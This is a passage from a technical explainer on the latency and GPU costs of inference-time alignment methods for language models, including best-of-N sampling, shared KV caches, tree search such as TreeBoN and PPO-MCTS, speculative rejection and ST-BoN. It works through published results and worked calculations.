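The candidates' own text accounts for 8,000 tokens in every row, or about one gigabyte with Llama 3 8B. Sharing the prompt can't reduce that part, though branches of a search tree can also share any text they have in common after the prompt. Sharing also doesn't reduce the arithmetic in the linear layers, where the model still has to process one new token for each candidate.

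PagedAttention saves space by storing the shared prompt's cache once, but each sequence still reads that cache separately at every step, as Athiwaratkun, Gonugondla and colleagues (2024) point out in *Bifurcated Attention*. Their method splits attention into two parts. The GPU reads the prompt's cache once per step and compares it with the newest token of every candidate in a single matrix multiplication. It then processes each candidate's own text separately and combines the results. The output and the number of operations are the same as with ordinary attention, but the GPU reads less cache, as the table shows.

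For a seven-billion-parameter model with contexts longer than 8,000 tokens, Athiwaratkun and colleagues report a speedup of more than 2.1 times with 16 samples and 6.2 times with 32. That model stores separate keys and values for every attention head. In Llama 3 8B, four heads share each set, which makes the cache a quarter of the size, so reading it once for all samples saves less time.

With a 16-billion-parameter code model and a 2,000-token context, the method also let them increase the number of samples from 5 to 128, which raised the chance that at least one program was correct from 59.0 to 84.6 per cent. But the chance that a correct program was among the three with the highest average log probability rose only from 55.2 to 58.1 per cent, so extra candidates help little without a scorer that can find the correct ones.

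Other systems share the reading in a similar way. *Hydragen* (2024) separates the common opening from the rest and calculates attention over it for all the sequences together. *Read Once, Answer Many* (2026) lists several more, including an attention method in the FlashInfer software library. *GraniKV* (2026) notes that with FlashInfer, the number of times the GPU reads the shared text at each step no longer depends on batch size.

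Even ordinary attention can run faster when requests share an opening, because a GPU keeps recently used data in a small, fast on-chip cache. Rathi and colleagues ran 500 requests that began with the same 10,000 tokens. When one request in the batch had a different opening, throughput fell by nearly half, and it stayed near that level with anything from two to 20 different openings. Candidates for one user's prompt could therefore run unusually fast on an otherwise empty machine, but would lose this advantage as soon as other people's prompts joined the batch.

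### What happens to everyone else's wait

Jacobson, Xie and Frazier (2026), in *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N*, describe two ways load delays users. More sequences lengthen each step, which raises TPOT. When the server is full, new requests must wait to start decoding, which raises TTFT. Best-of-N contributes to both delays, even for users who asked for only one reply.

Suppose a server can complete 20 replies a second and receives one request a second. It uses 5 per cent of its capacity, so a new request can start almost at once. If every request needs 16 candidates, the server uses 80 per cent. It is full at 1.25 requests a second, and at any higher rate the queue keeps growing. Even below that rate, waits become long because requests arrive irregularly. In the simplest queueing model, the average wait is proportional to load / (1 − load), so raising the load from 80 to 90 per cent more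 than doubles the wait.

*LLMRunner* (2026) reports that, with medium-length prompts, response time and TTFT both rose steeply once the server received more than 53 requests a second. If every candidate counted as a full request, best-of-16 would lower that limit to about three user requests a second. The real limit would be somewhat higher, because the server can process the prompt once for all the candidates.

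A short burst of requests adds less delay. Verma tested Qwen3-8B with runs of 200 requests, each with 256 tokens of input and 128 of output. Raising the average rate from 4 to 64 requests a second increased the median time to first token from 67 to 84 milliseconds and the 99th percentile from 80 to 124. All four times are far below the limits in the MLPerf tests. But at 64 requests a second, all 200 requests arrive in about three seconds, so the test doesn't show what happens when the load continues.

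Gandhi and colleagues measured a longer and more varied load, using models that write several parts of an answer at once, such as the points of an outline. These parallel branches give the person who asked a faster answer but make steps longer for everyone else in the batch. The test replayed requests patterned on Microsoft Azure traffic, with a target of 50 milliseconds per token. When the server ran every available branch at once, it produced more tokens per second, but steps during busy periods took over 150 milliseconds longer than without branches. On Qwen3-32B, fewer than half of the requests met their latency limits. There was some harm even when only one request in ten could use branches.

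That study used about three to five branches on average, fewer than the 16 candidates in the examples here, and all the branches ended up in the answer. Best-of-N discards all but one of its candidates, so the person who asks for them gets a better reply but no speedup to offset the longer steps.

*Taming Speculative Search for Test-Time Scaling in LLM Serving* (2026) tested a simple search method that starts extending candidates before it knows which ones to keep. This was about as fast as waiting, or slightly faster, when requests were few, but the extra candidates slowed the server when requests were frequent.

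### Changing the number of candidates with the load

Gandhi and colleagues' solution, PACE, sets the number of branches at every step. It first reserves time for one token per request, then uses up to 80 per cent of the time left before the most urgent token is due for extra branches. If the basic step takes 10 milliseconds and the most urgent token is due in 30, PACE can use 16 of the remaining 20 milliseconds. At 0.06 milliseconds per sequence, the figure behind the earlier table of step times, that allows about 266 extra sequences. If the token is due in 12 milliseconds, there is room for only 26. With PACE, 99 per cent of requests met their limits on Qwen3-32B, and the server completed 1.77 times as much work within those limits as it did without branches.

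A server could probably schedule candidates in the same way, since they don't depend on each other and pausing one leaves its cache in place. However, best-of-N can't choose a winner until the last candidate is complete, so under heavy load, dropping some candidates would be better than postponing them.

Jacobson and colleagues adjust the number of candidates without any information from inside the server. Their method generates a first batch, scores it and measures how long this took. It generates a second batch only if the expected improvement is worth the predicted wait. Let u be the share of the model's possible replies that score below the best one so far. The expected gain in that share from M more candidates is:

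M / (M + 1) − u + u^(M + 1) / (M + 1)

If the best reply so far beats 90 per cent of the alternatives, eight more candidates raise that share by 3.2 percentage points on average. If it beats 98 per cent, they add only 0.15 points. Ignoring the cost of computation, an operator willing to wait one second per point would accept a delay of up to 3.2 seconds in the first case and 0.15 seconds in the second.

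In simulations, Jacobson and colleagues compared their method with best-of-40 at equal quality, using a combined measure of computation and waiting. Their method reduced this measure most, by 28 per cent, when delays were weighted heavily and a batch took longer in proportion to its size, as on a full server. Under the same conditions, a version that ignored the measured time reduced it by 10 per cent. When batch size did not affect speed, the method saved almost nothing.

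The researchers drew the latencies from a probability distribution instead of measuring them on a live server. They also disclose that AI tools wrote most of the simulation code and that they did not review every line. In an interactive product, a second batch also roughly doubles the wait for the first word.

### Phones and other devices with one user

A phone usually generates text for one person, so most of its arithmetic capacity is idle during decoding. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute with Mobile NPU on Smartphones* (Hao, Wei and colleagues, 2025) uses this idle capacity to run parallel candidates on Qualcomm's neural processing unit (NPU), a part of the phone's chip designed for AI. The NPU multiplies matrices in tiles of 32 rows. Ordinary decoding fills only one row, so extra candidates can use the other 31.

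The crossover calculation also works for a phone. Hao and colleagues measured about 12 trillion operations a second and a memory speed of 60 gigabytes a second. With most of the weights taking 4.5 bits each, the crossover is about 56 sequences.

In practice, other parts of the system slow down earlier. Throughput rose with the number of candidates, but not in proportion. Because the NPU's address space is limited, the main processor had to calculate the logits, which took about half of the time or more with 16 candidates. Hao and colleagues expect better results once the NPU can calculate the logits too.

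Best-of-N still let small models compete with larger ones on mathematics problems. With it, the 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 was more accurate than the 3-billion version was without it, and the 3-billion version likewise beat the 7-billion one. Generating eight candidates with the 1.5-billion model took less energy than generating one reply with the 3-billion model, and the phone's total power stayed within 5 watts. These comparisons include the energy used for decoding but not for scoring.

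For alignment, the phone would also need a reward model. The 1.5-billion-parameter model used about 1.3 GiB of memory in total, and the weights of an eight-billion-parameter reward model would add 4.5 GB even at 4.5 bits each. A practical reward model for a phone would therefore have to be much smaller than those in most of the server experiments.

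## Why is tree search hard to fit into a live reply?

In tree search, the server repeatedly extends several unfinished replies (branches), scores them with a reward model, and chooses which to extend next. Unlike blockwise selection, this keeps several branches available, so the server can switch to another if an early favourite turns out badly. However, the server has to hold back any text on which the remaining branches differ.

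### What each search must finish before it commits text

Beam search keeps a fixed number of branches after every round. Suppose a server keeps two and draws four continuations from each. If all eight are equally likely to be kept, the best two come from the same branch about 43 per cent of the time. When they do, the server can show that branch's text. Otherwise it has to wait at least one more round. A good scorer shortens the wait because continuations of the better branch tend to score higher.

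More variety among the branches makes the wait longer. Hooper, Kim and colleagues (2025) observe in *ETS* that ordinary beam search tends to collapse to a few similar branches, which lowers its accuracy on mathematics problems. REBASE, which also continues some of the less promising branches, is more accurate than beam search. But the collapse would help a live reply because it settles the opening early.

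Look-ahead search generates text beyond each candidate block, scores the longer text and then discards the extension. With 32-token blocks and 64 tokens of look-ahead, the first block takes 96 decode steps, or 1.4 seconds at 15 milliseconds each, compared with 0.5 seconds without look-ahead. If the extensions run to the end of the reply, an ordinary reward model can score them, but the first block then takes about as long as best-of-N. The server also has to generate new endings for every later block, so a 500-token reply in 16 blocks takes about 4,000 steps, or a minute.

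Monte Carlo tree search repeatedly returns to the most promising parts of the tree, then commits to one token or step when its budget of attempts runs out. The first word can appear fairly soon, but each later token or step needs its own search.

### More hardware shortens a round, but the rounds remain

A simple model gives the time for a search that works in rounds:

search time = number of rounds × (expansion + scoring + synchronisation)

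Suppose a search generates a 480-token reply in 15 rounds, expanding 64 branches by 32 tokens each time. Other users' requests leave room for 16 branches on each GPU, so a single GPU has to run four groups one after another. A decode step takes 15 milliseconds, and scoring takes 0.2 seconds on one GPU. Synchronisation, which includes waiting for the slowest branch and rearranging the batch for the next round, takes 0.1 seconds regardless of the number of GPUs.

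| GPUs | Expansion | Scoring | Synchronisation | One round | 15 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.92 s | 0.20 s | 0.10 s | 2.22 s | 33.3 s |
| 2 | 0.96 s | 0.10 s | 0.10 s | 1.16 s | 17.4 s |
| 4 | 0.48 s | 0.05 s | 0.10 s | 0.63 s | 9.5 s |
| 8 | 0.48 s | 0.03 s | 0.10 s | 0.61 s | 9.1 s |

Adding the last four GPUs saves almost no time, because the first four already run all 64 branches in parallel. Even if scoring and synchronisation took no time, the search would still need 480 sequential decode steps, which take 7.2 seconds.

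The 0.1 seconds for synchronisation is optimistic if branches differ in length. *Taming Speculative Search for Test-Time Scaling in LLM Serving* measured beam search on mathematics problems, where each branch writes one step of a solution per round and the fast branches wait for the slow ones. The median share of running time spent waiting was roughly 20 to 55 per cent, and rose with problem difficulty. Scoring took more than a quarter of the total time when the generator and the scorer had seven billion parameters each.

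### TreeBoN: tree search for preferences

Qiu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *TreeBoN*, applied tree search to preference alignment. With their usual settings, it works as follows:

1. The base model writes 128 openings, each a quarter of the maximum reply length.
2. A scorer ranks the openings, and the server keeps the top 32.
3. The base model writes four continuations of each, which brings the number of branches back to 128.
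4. The server repeats the ranking and branching until the replies have four layers. An ordinary reward model then picks the winner.

TreeBoN therefore generates as many tokens as best-of-128. To score unfinished replies, it uses a second language model trained with DPO, and compares the probability this model gives each token with the base model's:

score = sum over positions k of (1/k) × log(DPO model's probability / base model's probability)

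The factor 1/k gives early tokens much more weight. If the DPO model gives a token twice the probability that the base model does, that token adds 0.69 to the score at position 1 but only 0.007 at position 100. Qiu and colleagues caution that this kind of score can be used only to compare texts of the same length. Layers of equal length help meet that condition and also keep branches from waiting for each other.

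GPT-4 compared TreeBoN's replies with those of best-of-128 at the same estimated compute. The table gives win rates averaged over four datasets, each with 100 prompts and three runs, for two DPO models.

| Maximum length | Win rate, SFR-Iterative-DPO-R | Win rate, iterative-DPO-final |
|---|---|---|
| 192 tokens | 63.1% | 62.3% |
| 384 tokens | 62.6% | 56.6% |
| 576 tokens | 59.4% | 52.5% |
| 768 tokens | 56.6% | 49.6% |

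The advantage shrinks as replies get longer, and it disappears with one of the DPO models. Much of it also comes from the scorer. Qiu and colleagues tested the tree and the scorer separately on AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions. Tree search that scored unfinished replies with an ordinary reward model had a win rate of only 51 to 53 per cent. Best-of-128 without the tree, using the SFR model's weighted score to pick the winner, reached 55 to 60 per cent. Adding the tree to that scorer raised the win rate by two to six points, depending on reply length.

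The poor result with the ordinary reward model led Qiu and colleagues to question whether such models can judge unfinished text at all. When they scored many replies to one prompt, the score after a third of the reply had almost no correlation with the final score, but Quamar and colleagues found a correlation of 0.51 after the first quarter. The two groups used different models and data, and a single prompt is a narrow test. However, pooling many prompts can inflate a correlation if some prompts get high scores whatever the reply.

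TreeBoN could save the most computation when it uses few branches. With only eight branches, it used about 6 per cent of the computation of best-of-128 and still won 54.5 per cent of comparisons at 384 tokens. The standard error was 2.9 points, so this could be a tie, but even a tie would be a good result for so little computation.

It is unclear whether this also saves time, because Qiu and colleagues give no wall-clock time per reply. They report only that one run takes 1 to 24 hours on an H100, depending on the tree. If a run covers 100 prompts, each reply takes 36 seconds to 14 minutes on average, though a production server would probably be much faster.

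On an idle machine, TreeBoN can't finish sooner than best-of-N, since a 384-token reply takes 384 decode steps either way and TreeBoN adds three rounds of scoring. On a shared machine, the eight-branch version could be much faster. By the rough constants used earlier for an eight-billion-parameter model on an H100, five users would each wait about 11 seconds for the reply to decode with 128 branches each, and about 3 seconds with eight. With eight branches, the server also keeps only two after each layer, as in the beam search example, so there is a fair chance it can show the first quarter of the reply by the halfway point, which is much less likely when it keeps 32.

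### Searching before every token

RLHF often uses an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO), which trains a value model alongside the language model. Developers usually discard the value model afterwards. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2023), in *Don't throw away your value model!*, used it to guide a Monte Carlo tree search, which they call PPO-MCTS. Before it commits a token, the server runs a set number of simulations with four stages each:

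1. **Select.** Starting from the text so far, the server follows the tree down to a point it has not yet explored.
2. **Expand.** The language model proposes the most likely next tokens at that point.
3. **Evaluate.** The value model predicts the final reward from there.
4. **Back up.** The server updates the visit counts and average values along the path.

In the selection stage, the server follows the token with the highest value of

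expected reward + c × probability × √(visits to the current text) / (1 + visits to the token)

where c sets how strongly the search favours neglected options. Suppose c is 1 and the server has visited the current text nine times. One token has an expected reward of 1.0, a probability of 0.6 and six visits, so it scores 1.26. Another has an expected reward of 1.1, a probability of 0.3 and two visits. It scores 1.40, so the server explores it next. After the last simulation, the server picks a token according to the visit counts.

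Each simulation changes the counts that steer the next one, so the server has to run them in order. Liu and colleagues estimate, but did not measure, that S simulations per token make decoding 2S times slower if the value model is as large as the language model. Their sentiment experiments used 50 simulations per token, which implies decoding 100 times slower. At 15 milliseconds per ordinary step, each token would take 1.5 seconds and a 500-token reply would take 12.5 minutes. The first token could still meet a two-second limit if prefill were quick, but the stream would run about eight times slower than people read. To keep up with a reader, the server could run only six simulations per token.

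The true slowdown may be smaller, because the server can reuse the part of the tree below the token it has chosen, and a second GPU could run the value model alongside the language model. Even with both changes, the simulations would still have to run one after another.

The search greatly improved results on narrow tasks. The success rate for continuing a negative text in a positive way rose from 52 to 87 per cent, while best-of-50, with the value model choosing the winner, stayed at 51. The gains were much smaller for a helpful and harmless chatbot, the task closest to an interactive product. The average reward rose from 1.72 to 1.75, and people preferred the replies by a margin of five percentage points. When Liu and colleagues used the value model to choose each token without a tree, the chatbot's reward fell to 0.89. The tree search therefore helped, but few chatbot users would accept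 such a delay for so small an improvement.

### Sharing the cache between branches

Branches of a tree have more text in common than independent candidates do, so they can share more of the KV cache. *SGLang* (2023) introduced RadixAttention, which keeps the caches of prompts and generated text in a radix tree and stores each shared prefix once. When a new branch starts with a stored prefix, the server reuses its cache and computes only the rest. *Saffron-1* (2025) uses a similar structure for a tree search aimed at safety.

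The storage saved by sharing steps depends on which branches survive. Suppose each branch has four steps, A and B share their first three, and C shares nothing with either. The server has to store five steps to keep A and B, but eight to keep A and C.

Hooper and colleagues found that the amount of cache the branches share can affect speed more than the amount of arithmetic. They ran beam search and REBASE with 256 branches and a 34-billion-parameter model. The two methods needed similar numbers of model calls and similar amounts of arithmetic, but REBASE took substantially longer because its more varied branches shared less cache. If the caches don't all fit in memory, the server has to process the branches in groups and reload the weights for each group. Qiu and colleagues compared TreeBoN and best-of-N at matched amounts of arithmetic, so their results don't show which is faster.

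Hooper and colleagues' own method, Efficient Tree Search, chooses a set of branches by balancing their rewards, the number of steps the server has to store, and how much the branches differ in meaning. Compared with REBASE, it made the cache 1.8 times smaller and raised throughput 1.4 times, while solving 52.8 per cent of mathematics problems instead of 52.0. These figures don't measure how long a single reply takes. In each round, the server must also group the branches by meaning and solve a small optimisation problem before it can continue.

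A search that can return to an abandoned branch needs still more memory to keep that branch's cache, unless the server rebuilds the cache when needed. *ArborKV* (2026) tested such searches with Llama 3.1 8B on a 24-gigabyte GPU, allowing 256 expansions of up to 128 tokens per node. Even if each expansion adds only one branch, the full tree needs 4.3 gigabytes of cache, more than half of the space left after loading the weights.

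### Uneven branches and stalls

Continuous batching works best when requests decode steadily. In a tree search, branches finish at different times, leave gaps in the batch while they wait for scores, then return together as a burst of new branches. Other users' requests can fill the gaps, but they then compete with the burst that follows. If the scorer runs on the same GPU, each round of scoring also interrupts decoding for everyone.

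A server can avoid the waiting by extending fast branches early, but this causes the slowdown under load described earlier. In *Taming Speculative Search*, it raised the number of active branches per request from about three to six and required two to three times as many scoring calls. With more than about eight simultaneous requests, tokens took longer than with ordinary beam search.

The paper's system, SpecScale, reduces the extra work in three ways. It drops a branch as soon as enough others have beaten its score. It runs the model once for all branches whose text is still identical, which helps because 25 to 50 per cent of the tokens were common across branches. It also collects scoring jobs, typically until they contain about 2,048 tokens, and processes them together. At an average of about 75 milliseconds per token, SpecScale handled 1.6 requests a second on one A100, which is twice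 as many as an earlier system, FastTTS, but still few for a public chat service.

### Choosing between sampling and search by the clock

Token counts are a poor guide to how long a user waits. Wang and colleagues found that voting was faster than longer reasoning even though it used nine times as many tokens. Tree search loses part of this speed advantage because its branches have to stop and wait for scores.

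*Latency and Token-Aware Test-Time Compute* therefore includes both costs when it chooses among voting, best-of-N and beam search for each question:

utility = predicted accuracy − a × tokens − b × seconds

The operator sets a and b. If beam search raises the chance of a correct answer from 40 to 50 per cent but takes 40 seconds instead of 8, it is worth using only if the operator's penalty for each extra second is less than about 0.3 percentage points of accuracy (ignoring the penalty for tokens). In the experiments, beam search was the most accurate method but needed by far the most computation. When the penalty for delay was low, the system often chose beam search and reached nearly 50 per cent accuracy in about 40 seconds per question. As the penalty increased, it moved to lighter methods.

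The system predicts each method's latency from its past average, measured on an A100 handling one question at a time. Those averages would be too low on a busy server, probably by more for some methods than others. The adaptive best-of-N method of Jacobson and colleagues instead uses the current request's latency, but it decides only whether to generate additional full replies. A system could combine the two ideas by using live measurements to choose between sampling and search.

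Nearly all these timings come from mathematics problems, so they are only indirect evidence about preference alignment. Someone who asks for a solution may be willing to wait for the whole text, unlike someone reading a conversational reply as it arrives. Some shortcuts also depend on the subject. SpecScale ends a round early once enough branches have the maximum score of 1.0, which its mathematics scorers often give. Preference scores under the Bradley–Terry model have no maximum, so no score would rule out a better one among the remaining branches.

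Preference scorers may also be less reliable. *A Survey on LLM Test-Time Compute via Search* (2025) cites a finding that tree search can be 10 to 20 times slower than repeatedly revising one answer, especially if the scorer distinguishes good from bad less than 90 per cent of the time. Mudgal and colleagues' reward model agreed with people's choices 71 per cent of the time. The two percentages measure different things, but with a less accurate scorer, the server can safely prune fewer branches and so has more to extend.

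## How much time does stopping weak candidates early save?

Best-of-N uses most of its computation on replies that it discards. Sun and colleagues propose speculative rejection, which scores unfinished candidates and stops the weak ones. Despite its name, it is a different technique from speculative decoding. It prunes candidates as a tree search does, but it never branches, so each survivor is one continuous sample from the base model.

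### Filling the memory, then cutting

To use the memory that best-of-N leaves empty early on, speculative rejection works as follows:

1. From the prompt length and the free memory, the server works out how many candidates to start. There can be thousands, far more than the memory could hold at full length.
2. The base model extends all of them in parallel until the memory is nearly full.
3. A reward model scores every partial reply. The server stops the lowest-scoring fraction α and frees their caches.
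4. The survivors continue until the memory fills again, and the server makes another cut.
5. Once every remaining candidate is complete, the server returns the one with the highest final score.

Suppose the GPU has room for 360,000 tokens of cache, roughly what an 80-gigabyte card has left after loading a base model and a reward model of eight billion parameters each. The server starts 3,600 candidates and drops half each time the memory fills, which happens when the candidates reach 100, 200, 400, 800 and 1,600 tokens. The table compares this with running all 3,600 candidates to the end, ignoring the prompt and assuming all replies have the same length.

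| Reply length | Candidates that finish | Tokens generated | Tokens for best-of-3,600 | Saving | GPUs to run best-of-3,600 at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 450 | 0.77 million | 1.8 million | 58% | 5 |
| 2,000 | 112 | 1.1 million | 7.2 million | 84% | 20 |

Stopping weak candidates early saves much more time on long replies because the server makes most of the cuts before those replies are half finished. A higher α removes more candidates at each cut and makes fewer cuts. A lower α keeps more good candidates and tends to give a better final score, but it takes slightly longer because the batches stay larger and the reward model runs more often.

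### Do partial scores predict final ones?

The method depends on a reward model that can rank replies before they are complete. Sun and colleagues illustrate this with a request for help stealing from someone's bank account. A reply that opened with a refusal scored 2.92 when partly written and 8.19 when complete. One that opened by describing how hackers begin scored −1.88 and then −0.50.

They also generated 1,000 replies to a single prompt with Llama-3-8B-Instruct and scored each after 256 tokens and again at the end. Stopping every reply whose score at 256 tokens was lower than the eventual winner's would have saved about 85.5 per cent of the tokens and still returned the same winner. This is an ideal cut-off, since a server can't know in advance which reply will win.

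The size of the saving also depends on whether it accounts for the tokens generated before the cut. Every reply longer than 256 tokens had already used 256 by then. If the 85.5 per cent figure includes those tokens, the replies must have averaged at least 1,770 tokens. For replies of 500 tokens, even a perfect cut at that point could save no more than 49 per cent.

Sun and colleagues ran a broader test on 100 AlpacaFarm prompts and found positive correlations between partial and final scores. They calculated each correlation among replies to the same prompt, which are the replies a server has to compare. Differences between prompts therefore can't inflate these correlations, although they may have inflated Quamar and colleagues' figure. However, Qiu and colleagues found almost no correlation in their one-prompt test. The evidence therefore supports using partial scores to discard the worst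 candidates more strongly than it supports using them to pick the best one early.

### What the 16 to 32 GPUs measure

In the main experiments, speculative rejection ran on one H100 GPU, and best-of-N ran with increasing numbers of candidates until it reached the same reward. Best-of-N could finish a batch of at most 120 candidates on one GPU, and each doubling of N after that needed twice as many GPUs, up to 3,840 candidates on 32. For configurations above eight GPUs, Sun and colleagues repeated runs on eight. With Llama-3-8B as the base model and RM-Mistral-7B as the reward model, best-of-N needed between 16 and 32 GPUs to match the reward that speculative rejection reached on one.

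GPT-4-Turbo then compared the replies with those of best-of-120, this time with a reward model called ArmoRM. The table gives some of the win rates as percentages.

| Method | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-480 | 61.3 | 58.9 | 50.5 | 56.9 |
| Best-of-1,920 | 75.2 | 60.6 | 51.9 | 62.5 |
| Best-of-3,840 | 76.1 | 59.2 | 53.4 | 62.9 |
| Speculative rejection, α = 0.5 | 69.4 | 73.6 | 55.5 | 66.2 |

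Each result covers 100 prompts, and Sun and colleagues give no error bars. The standard error is about five points, so the small lead over best-of-3,840 with Llama-3-8B-Instruct could easily be chance. The large lead with Llama-3-8B is odd, since a method that discards candidates can't get a higher reward than completing all of them would. The method may have started with more than 3,840 candidates, or GPT-4-Turbo's judgments may have differed from the reward model's scores.

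Llama-3-8B-Instruct gained the least. Sun and colleagues say this is because it is already better aligned and writes shorter replies, which leave fewer chances to stop weak candidates. An interactive product would normally use an instruction-tuned model like this one, so its column is probably the best guide to what a chat service could expect.

The efficiency figures count GPU time, which is the running time multiplied by the number of GPUs. Another experiment in the same paper shows how much GPU time can differ from the time a user waits. It used the average log probability of each reply as the reward, so it didn't need a reward model. The last column of the table compares the two methods on a single GPU by dividing one speedup by the other.

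| Model | Best-of-120, speedup over best-of-3,840 | Speculative rejection, speedup over best-of-3,840 | Time relative to best-of-120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 33.3× | 76.9× | 0.43× |
| Llama-3-8B | 31.9× | 30.6× | 1.04× |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 29.5× | 12.1× | 2.4× |

With Llama-3-8B, speculative rejection's "speedup" of about 30 means that the user waits as long as they would for best-of-120. An operator with 32 GPUs could have delivered best-of-3,840 in about the same time. With the instruction-tuned model, speculative rejection took more than twice as long as best-of-120, although its replies had a higher average probability than those from best-of-3,840.

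Speculative rejection also had a software advantage. Best-of-N ran on the standard generation function in Hugging Face Transformers, a general-purpose library, while speculative rejection ran on a purpose-built system that reserved its cache in advance. Sun and colleagues attribute part of the surprising Mistral-7B result to the library's inefficient attention code. Running best-of-N on a serving engine such as vLLM would probably narrow the gap.

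The scoring can take nearly as long as the decoding. By the rough constants used earlier for an eight-billion-parameter model on an H100, the 500-token example with 3,600 candidates takes about 24 seconds to decode. If the reward model rereads all the surviving text at each cut, it adds at least 21 seconds, for a total of 45. Best-of-720, the most that fits in the same memory at full length, takes about 20 seconds including scoring. Five GPUs could therefore finish best-of-3,600 in 20 seconds, for 100 seconds of GPU time. Speculative rejection uses less than half as much GPU time but makes the user wait more than twice as long. (The constants come from batches of up to 128 sequences, so these times are only a rough guide.)

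All of this assumes that one prompt has the GPU to itself. On a shared server, other users' caches take up memory that the method needs, and a request that filled the rest would force new requests to wait. An operator could instead give each request a fixed share of the memory. If 20 users each had room for 18,000 tokens, each could start 180 candidates and finish about 22. But if they all started together, the server would still have to decode 3,600 sequences at once.

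Nothing can stream either. In the 500-token example, 450 candidates are still in the running when they finish, and any of them could win.

### Letting the last survivor stream

The wait becomes much shorter if the server keeps cutting until one candidate remains. That candidate has won, whatever it goes on to write, so the server can show the text so far and stream the rest. If this happens after c tokens:

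first visible word = prefill + c × TPOT + scoring

Suppose a server starts 16 candidates and halves their number after 32, 64, 96 and 128 tokens. At the speeds used earlier, the first word appears after 2 + 128 × 0.015, or about 3.9 seconds, plus four rounds of scoring, compared with 13.5 seconds for best-of-16. For a 500-token reply, the server generates 1,332 tokens instead of 8,000, which is 83 per cent fewer.

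Stopping weak candidates early also helps other users. With 30 people at different stages of their replies, this schedule averages about 2.7 active candidates per person. Under the same rough constants, a decode step takes 12 milliseconds, compared with 36 when everyone runs best-of-16 to the end. Decoding time before the first word falls from 27 seconds to about 1.5. Scoring would add to both figures.

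Speculative rejection as published cuts candidates only when memory is nearly full, and 16 candidates of ordinary length never fill an 80-gigabyte card. An operator would have to schedule the cuts by token count to get this behavior.

The drawback is that the server chooses on weaker evidence. If partial and final scores follow a joint normal distribution with correlation ρ, the candidate with the best partial score has an average final reward of

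mean + ρ × c(N) × σ

where σ is the standard deviation of the final rewards and c(N) is the expected maximum of N standard normal draws, as in the delay formula for best-of-N. The table converts this into the number of complete candidates that would give the same average reward, for a server that makes a single early choice.

| Correlation ρ | Early choice among 16 is worth | Early choice among 128 is worth |
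|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | best-of-2 | best-of-3 |
| 0.5 | best-of-3 | best-of-6 |
| 0.7 | best-of-6 | best-of-18 |
| 0.9 | best-of-11 | about best-of-60 |

If early scores have a correlation of 0.5 with final scores, choosing early would take more than 2,000 candidates to match a full best-of-16. Cutting candidates at several checkpoints should work better than cutting only at the first, because the later decisions use more text. Still, an operator who commits early to get a fast first word should expect only part of the benefit of best-of-N.

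### ST-BoN: committing after a few dozen tokens

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Sampling-Efficient Test-Time Scaling*, commit to one candidate very early. Their method, self-truncating best-of-N (ST-BoN), has three stages:

1. The model generates N candidates until no two of them are identical.
2. It generates a further 20 tokens of each. At every step, the server measures which candidate is most similar to the others.
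3. The server keeps the candidate that came out most similar most often, stops the others and finishes the reply.

The server measures similarity between candidates using the model's hidden states. For each candidate, it averages these vectors over the text so far, separately in each layer, and condenses the changes in size and direction from layer to layer into one number. The candidate whose number is closest to the rest wins that step. The reasoning is that lines of thought that agree are more likely to be right.

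In the paper's example, five candidates had all diverged after 18 tokens, so the server could choose one after 38. The finished reply had 359 tokens. If the other four candidates would have been equally long, stopping them early meant the server generated 511 tokens instead of 1,795.

In tests with Llama-3-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems, ST-BoN nearly halved the time to a complete answer, and the saving grew with the number of candidates. The published version by Wang and colleagues reports 50 per cent lower latency and over 80 per cent less memory, not counting the model's weights. It also reports 70 to 80 per cent less computation at equal performance. The preprint measures computation as relative memory multiplied by relative time, so a method that took half as long and used 40 per cent of the memory would count as using 80 per cent less computation.

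The benefit could be larger than the latency figure for someone reading the reply as it streams, because the experiments timed whole answers. At 15 milliseconds per token, the server in the example would choose a candidate after 0.6 seconds of decoding, while best-of-5 would take 5.4 seconds to complete replies of the same length. ST-BoN's comparisons between candidates would add some delay, and these timings again come from Hugging Face Transformers on A100 GPUs.

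Some text could appear even sooner. In one chemistry example, all five candidates began with "To solve this problem, we need to", so the server could show the user those words before choosing a candidate.

However, ST-BoN uses no reward model, so an operator can't steer it towards a stated preference, such as gentler or shorter replies. It picks the most typical candidate, which probably shares any fault that most candidates have. Yet Wang and colleagues report that on AlpacaFarm, with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, ST-BoN did better than best-of-N with ArmoRM, the reward model that Sun and colleagues used for their win rates. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the limits of current reward models. Picking the most typical reply may also simply avoid bad ones, which would help on average without aligning the model with a particular preference.

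An operator could keep the timetable and replace the similarity measure with a reward model or value function. Judging preferences from 38 tokens would be the main difficulty. Even when the goal was correctness, Wang and colleagues found that a longer comparison window kept improving results on one set of mathematics problems, where solutions are long. Each additional 20 tokens would delay the first word by 0.3 seconds at the speed assumed here.

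ST-BoN also needs the model's hidden states, which neither a closed model's API nor vLLM's logits processors provide.

### Stopping between whole replies

Other methods finish every reply they start but try to start fewer. *ABoN* (Raman, Asi and Kale, 2025) divides a fixed budget of replies among several prompts. The server first generates a few replies to each prompt and estimates how the rewards are distributed. It then assigns the remaining replies one at a time, each to the prompt with the largest expected gain.

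The paper's example has two prompts and a budget of 50 replies. Each reply to the easy prompt has a 95 per cent chance of success, and each reply to the hard one has a 5 per cent chance. With 25 replies per prompt, the expected number of solved prompts is 1.72. If the server first generates ten replies to each prompt and then uses the other 30 on whichever is still unsolved, the expected number rises to 1.87.

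ABoN performed about as well as an even split of a 20 per cent larger budget in tests on 50 batches of prompts with 12 pairs of language and reward models. Raman and colleagues limited ABoN to two rounds because every extra round adds delay.

This works only if there are other prompts to share the budget with. As Jacobson and colleagues point out, ABoN always spends the full budget on a single prompt, so it generates as many replies as best-of-N and takes twice as long. A busy server has many prompts in progress, but they arrive at different times, and holding one back to form a batch would delay it further. Raman and colleagues have in mind a personal device with a small model and a handful of prompts.

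Another approach is to predict the right number of candidates from the prompt alone, without an exploratory round. Jacobson and colleagues describe an earlier system by Damani and colleagues that does this with a trained predictor. Developers must retrain the predictor for each new subject, language model, decoding strategy or budget.

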